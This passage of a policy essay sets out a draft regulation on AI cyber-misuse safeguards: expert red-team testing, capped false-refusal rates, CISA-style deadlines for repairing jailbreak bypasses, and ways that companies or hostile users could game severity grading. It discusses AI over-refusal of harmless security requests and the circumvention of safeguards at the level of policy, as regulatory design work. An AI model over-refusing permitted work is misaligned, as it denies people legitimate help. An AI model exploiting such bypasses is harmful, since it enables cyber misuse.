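The combined draft keeps the prescriptive draft's easily checked measures, the performance-based draft's expert test and the ratcheting draft's response to events.

1. Basics. The provider shall train the model to refuse serious cyber misuse, filter requests and answers, monitor accounts for repeated attempts, and accept reports of bypasses from anyone. It may replace a measure with another if the new product passes the test in clause 2. It shall tell the regulator about every condition in which protection drops, and keep records of tests, bypasses and repairs for three years.
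2. Tested floor. Each January and July, ten independent experts shall attack the product for 40 hours each. No method may obtain serious cyber misuse on 19 or more of 25 tasks that the provider has never seen. The product may refuse at most 5% of harmless security requests. The provider shall measure that rate within a week of every update and correct any excess within 30 days.
3. Repairs. The provider shall grade each bypass on the day it has enough detail to reproduce it, and the regulator shall confirm or change the grade within three days. For a critical bypass, the provider shall have a temporary block in place within 24 hours and a lasting repair within 14 days. For a low-severity bypass, it has 90 days.
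4. Review. Each January the regulator shall publish a new version of the test, which takes effect a year later. It shall raise the 400 hours to the highest level that two unrelated developers have reached, and remove any harm for which openly available tools already give the same help. If it misses the date, the hours rise by 10%.
5. Sanctions. A missing measure or missed deadline costs $100,000 a day. Hiding a bypass or a weakened setting costs up to 2% of yearly revenue.

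The basics resemble what developers already do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices: filtering the training data, further training to make the model safer, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Clause 1 omits data filtering because it would be hard to remove a model's knowledge of cyberattacks without also removing much of what it knows about ordinary programming. The clause also leaves identity checks to the provider, since a general-purpose product has many users who will never ask about hacking.

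Clause 3 borrows from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which in June 2026 replaced its directive on known exploited software flaws. Under the new one, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a federal agency's deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers already exploit?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
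- Does the attacker gain total control or only partial control?

If every answer points to danger, the agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The mildest flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. According to the security company Tenable, CISA's first analysis of one large agency put 1% of cases in the three-day group and over 60% in the group that could wait. Short deadlines are easier to defend when they apply to few cases. An AI regulator should check whether its severity grades divide cases in similar proportions.

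CISA answers three of the questions itself, so the agency has to establish only whether its own system is exposed. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* shows that, for an unlisted flaw that attackers can automate and use to take total control, the deadline is three days if the system is exposed and 60 days if it isn't. Inside Privacy explains that an agency can change a system's deadline by taking it off the internet. An AI rule could likewise allow more time for a lasting repair if the developer suspends the affected function.

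The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. Clause 3 avoids the first gap because its deadline starts when the provider learns of the flaw, and reduces the second by requiring a temporary block. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt CISA's deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date, so private companies should soon have experience to report too.

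Under the fourth draft, Larkfield would have to block a critical bypass within a day instead of 44 days or 11 months. That is demanding but conceivable. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe retrains its model and filters on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Larkfield would also have to fix the excess false refusals within 37 days of the update. Testing on unseen tasks in July would probably show that it had trained on the old ones. It would have a year's notice before having to match its rivals' stronger defences. Blocked users could still move to an open-weight model, but the yearly review would at least remove restrictions that no longer prevented anything.

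### The weakest clause

Clause 3 is the weakest because the company grades each bypass first. If Larkfield grades a critical bypass as low, it gets 90 days to repair it and doesn't need a temporary block. The regulator should correct the grade within three days, but it can do so only with enough skilled staff. If the correction took three weeks, Larkfield could leave the bypass open for that long.

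An evasive company could reply that a report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the bypass, so that the deadline never starts. It could also claim that other tools already give the same help, or repair only the exact wording in the report. It could even avoid looking for bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered. The 2% penalty for hiding a bypass does little if the company has deliberately avoided learning about it.

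Hostile users could exploit the same clause too. Someone with a powerful method could show the public only a weak version, which would get a low grade and a slow repair. A criminal group could report a real bypass just before an attack, hoping the emergency block would deprive defenders of the model when they needed it. Others could flood the reporting channel with trivial submissions.

It would help if the regulator regraded a random sample of the bypasses that companies had marked as low severity, and if vetted security teams kept their access during an emergency block. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing statistics on jailbreaks, including how long each company takes to fix them and how often its managers overrule an independent grader. A company that regularly marked serious bypasses as minor would then be easier to spot. Even with these additions, someone would still have to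 judge severity quickly and with incomplete evidence, however well the rule is worded.

### Questions for reviewing a draft

1. Which company has the duty, and does it control the safeguard?
2. Does the definition of the harm leave out work that defenders do every day?
3. What share of the test tasks must an attack succeed on, and could a product pass while failing every unfamiliar task?
4. Who has seen the tasks, counting those in the developer's own logs?
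5. Do the testers attack the version and settings that customers use?
6. How many days may a company lawfully leave a public bypass open if it does the minimum?
7. What starts the repair deadline, and can the company delay that moment?
8. Who grades severity, who can change the grade, and how quickly?
9. Who measures false refusals between official tests?
10. Can a company adopt a better measure without waiting for an amendment?
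11. How much notice do companies get before the pass mark rises, and what happens if the regulator misses a review?
12. Does a company that reports its own bypass end up worse off than one that never looked?
13. Which records would prove a breach, who holds them, and for how long?
14. Where will blocked users go, and how much harm could they do there?
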